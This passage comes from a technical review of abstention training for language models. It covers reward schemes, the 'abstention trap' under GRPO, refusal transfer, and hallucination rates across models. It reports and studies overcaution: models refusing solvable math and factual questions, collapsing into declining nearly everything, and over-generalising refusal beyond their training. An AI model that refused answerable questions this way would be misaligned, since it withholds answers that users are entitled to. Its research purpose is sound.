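The opposite fault is declining questions that the model would have gotten right. In the Qwen3-8B experiment, accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. The model declined 55.2% of PopQA, so it got at most 44.8% right, and its accuracy there fell by less than 8 percentage points. It would therefore have gotten most of the declined questions wrong.

Song and colleagues' models also lost some accuracy on answerable math, usually 5 points or less. One likely cause is flawed training data. In a sample the researchers checked, about 13% of o3-mini's edits had failed to produce a proper unanswerable problem, so training sometimes rewarded the models for refusing a solvable one. Refusals can't explain all the losses. The 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 10 points on the AMC set, which has only 40 problems, although it had barely learned to refuse. Larger shares of unanswerable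 problems in the training data lowered accuracy more. At 50%, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55% to 45%.

A three-level reward can also produce a model that declines nearly everything. *KARL* (2026) calls this the "abstention trap" and describes how it arises on real search queries. Early in training, many groups of sampled responses contain only errors and refusals, so GRPO makes refusals more likely. When a group contains only refusals, GRPO makes no update from it. If a model declines 99% of the time, 92% of its groups of eight contain only refusals, so training almost never reinforces the correct answers it could have given.

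*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) bases a direct objection to Kalai and colleagues on this, and calls its results "the dynamical caveat" to scoring with error penalties. The threshold formula treats the chance of being right as fixed, but training can raise it. With a penalty of 1, a model that is right 30% of the time scores best by declining now, even if practice would have raised its accuracy to 70%. The objection applies to penalties used as a training reward, not to their use in tests. The paper's remedy is close to RLCR.

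Two other methods vary the reward for declining according to how often the model succeeds on the question. In *TIAR* (2026), the reward runs from 1 when every attempt fails to −1 when every attempt succeeds. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains search agents, starts the reward at 1 minus the estimated chance of success and adjusts it when the agent declines too much or too little overall. Both methods strengthen the incentive to decline very hard questions and answer very easy ones. But before that adjustment, both still favor answering exactly when the chance of success is above 50%, as *TruthRL* does.

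### Whether refusals carry over to new topics

Song and colleagues trained their models only on math, yet Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on SelfAware's factual questions rose from 9% to 99%. They take this as evidence that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. But the study tested answerable questions only in math and physics, and a model that had learned to refuse any factual question would also score close to 100% on SelfAware. A convincing test of transfer needs answerable and unanswerable questions on the same new topic.

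*AbstentionBench* has both, and its results are less encouraging. Tülu 3's drop on questions with missing details shows that a model can learn to decline one kind of question without learning to decline another. A prompt describing when to decline helped more broadly, raising recall in both ordinary and reasoning models with no significant increase in unnecessary refusals.

### Wrong answers and refusals in current models

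Kirichenko and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025 and found that size made almost no difference to how well Llama models declined. Newer models differ widely. The independent tester Artificial Analysis publishes a "hallucination rate" for its AA-Omniscience test of factual knowledge. Of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, this is the share it answers wrongly instead of declining. arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a blog post from June, quotes rates of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86% for GPT-5.5, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% for GLM-5.2. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that by November Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate of any model that got at least 45% of the questions right. The test had changed version by then, so the comparison with the June figures is only rough.

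Suppose two models each answer half the questions correctly. If the first has an error rate of 86% on the other half, it answers 43% of all questions wrongly and declines 7%. If the second has a rate of 4.2%, it answers about 2% wrongly and declines 48%. The rate doesn't show how many of those declined questions the second model could have answered correctly, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

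OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a chapter on hallucinations that covers the model's performance in cases that users flagged. These cases come from real use, but they can include only the errors that users noticed.

### One threshold for every user

A model trained to decline to answer when its confidence is below 75% applies that threshold to everyone. Someone brainstorming for a quiz might welcome an answer with a 60% chance of being right, but the model withholds it. A pharmacist who needs 95% certainty gets both 80% and 99% answers and can't tell which are which. If the model states its confidence instead, both users can apply their own thresholds.

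The relationship between the two can be made exact. Rescale the penalty rule so that a right answer earns 1 − *t* and a wrong one costs *t*, which leaves the threshold unchanged. Stating a confidence *q* amounts to answering every user whose threshold is below *q* and declining for the others. If users' thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average reward for a right answer is

$$\int_0^q (1-t)\,dt=\tfrac12\bigl[1-(1-q)^2\bigr]$$

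and for a wrong answer it is

$$-\int_0^q t\,dt=-\tfrac12\,q^2$$

These are exactly half the rewards that RLCR gives. Rewarding correctness minus the Brier score is therefore the same as training a model to decline correctly at every threshold, while a three-level reward trains it to do so at only one.

Kalai and colleagues point out that stated probabilities can sound unnatural, as in "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th." They instead propose putting a confidence threshold in the prompt, so that each user can choose how cautious the model should be without reading any numbers. But the user must choose the threshold before seeing the answer, and must ask again to see how the model would respond at a different one.
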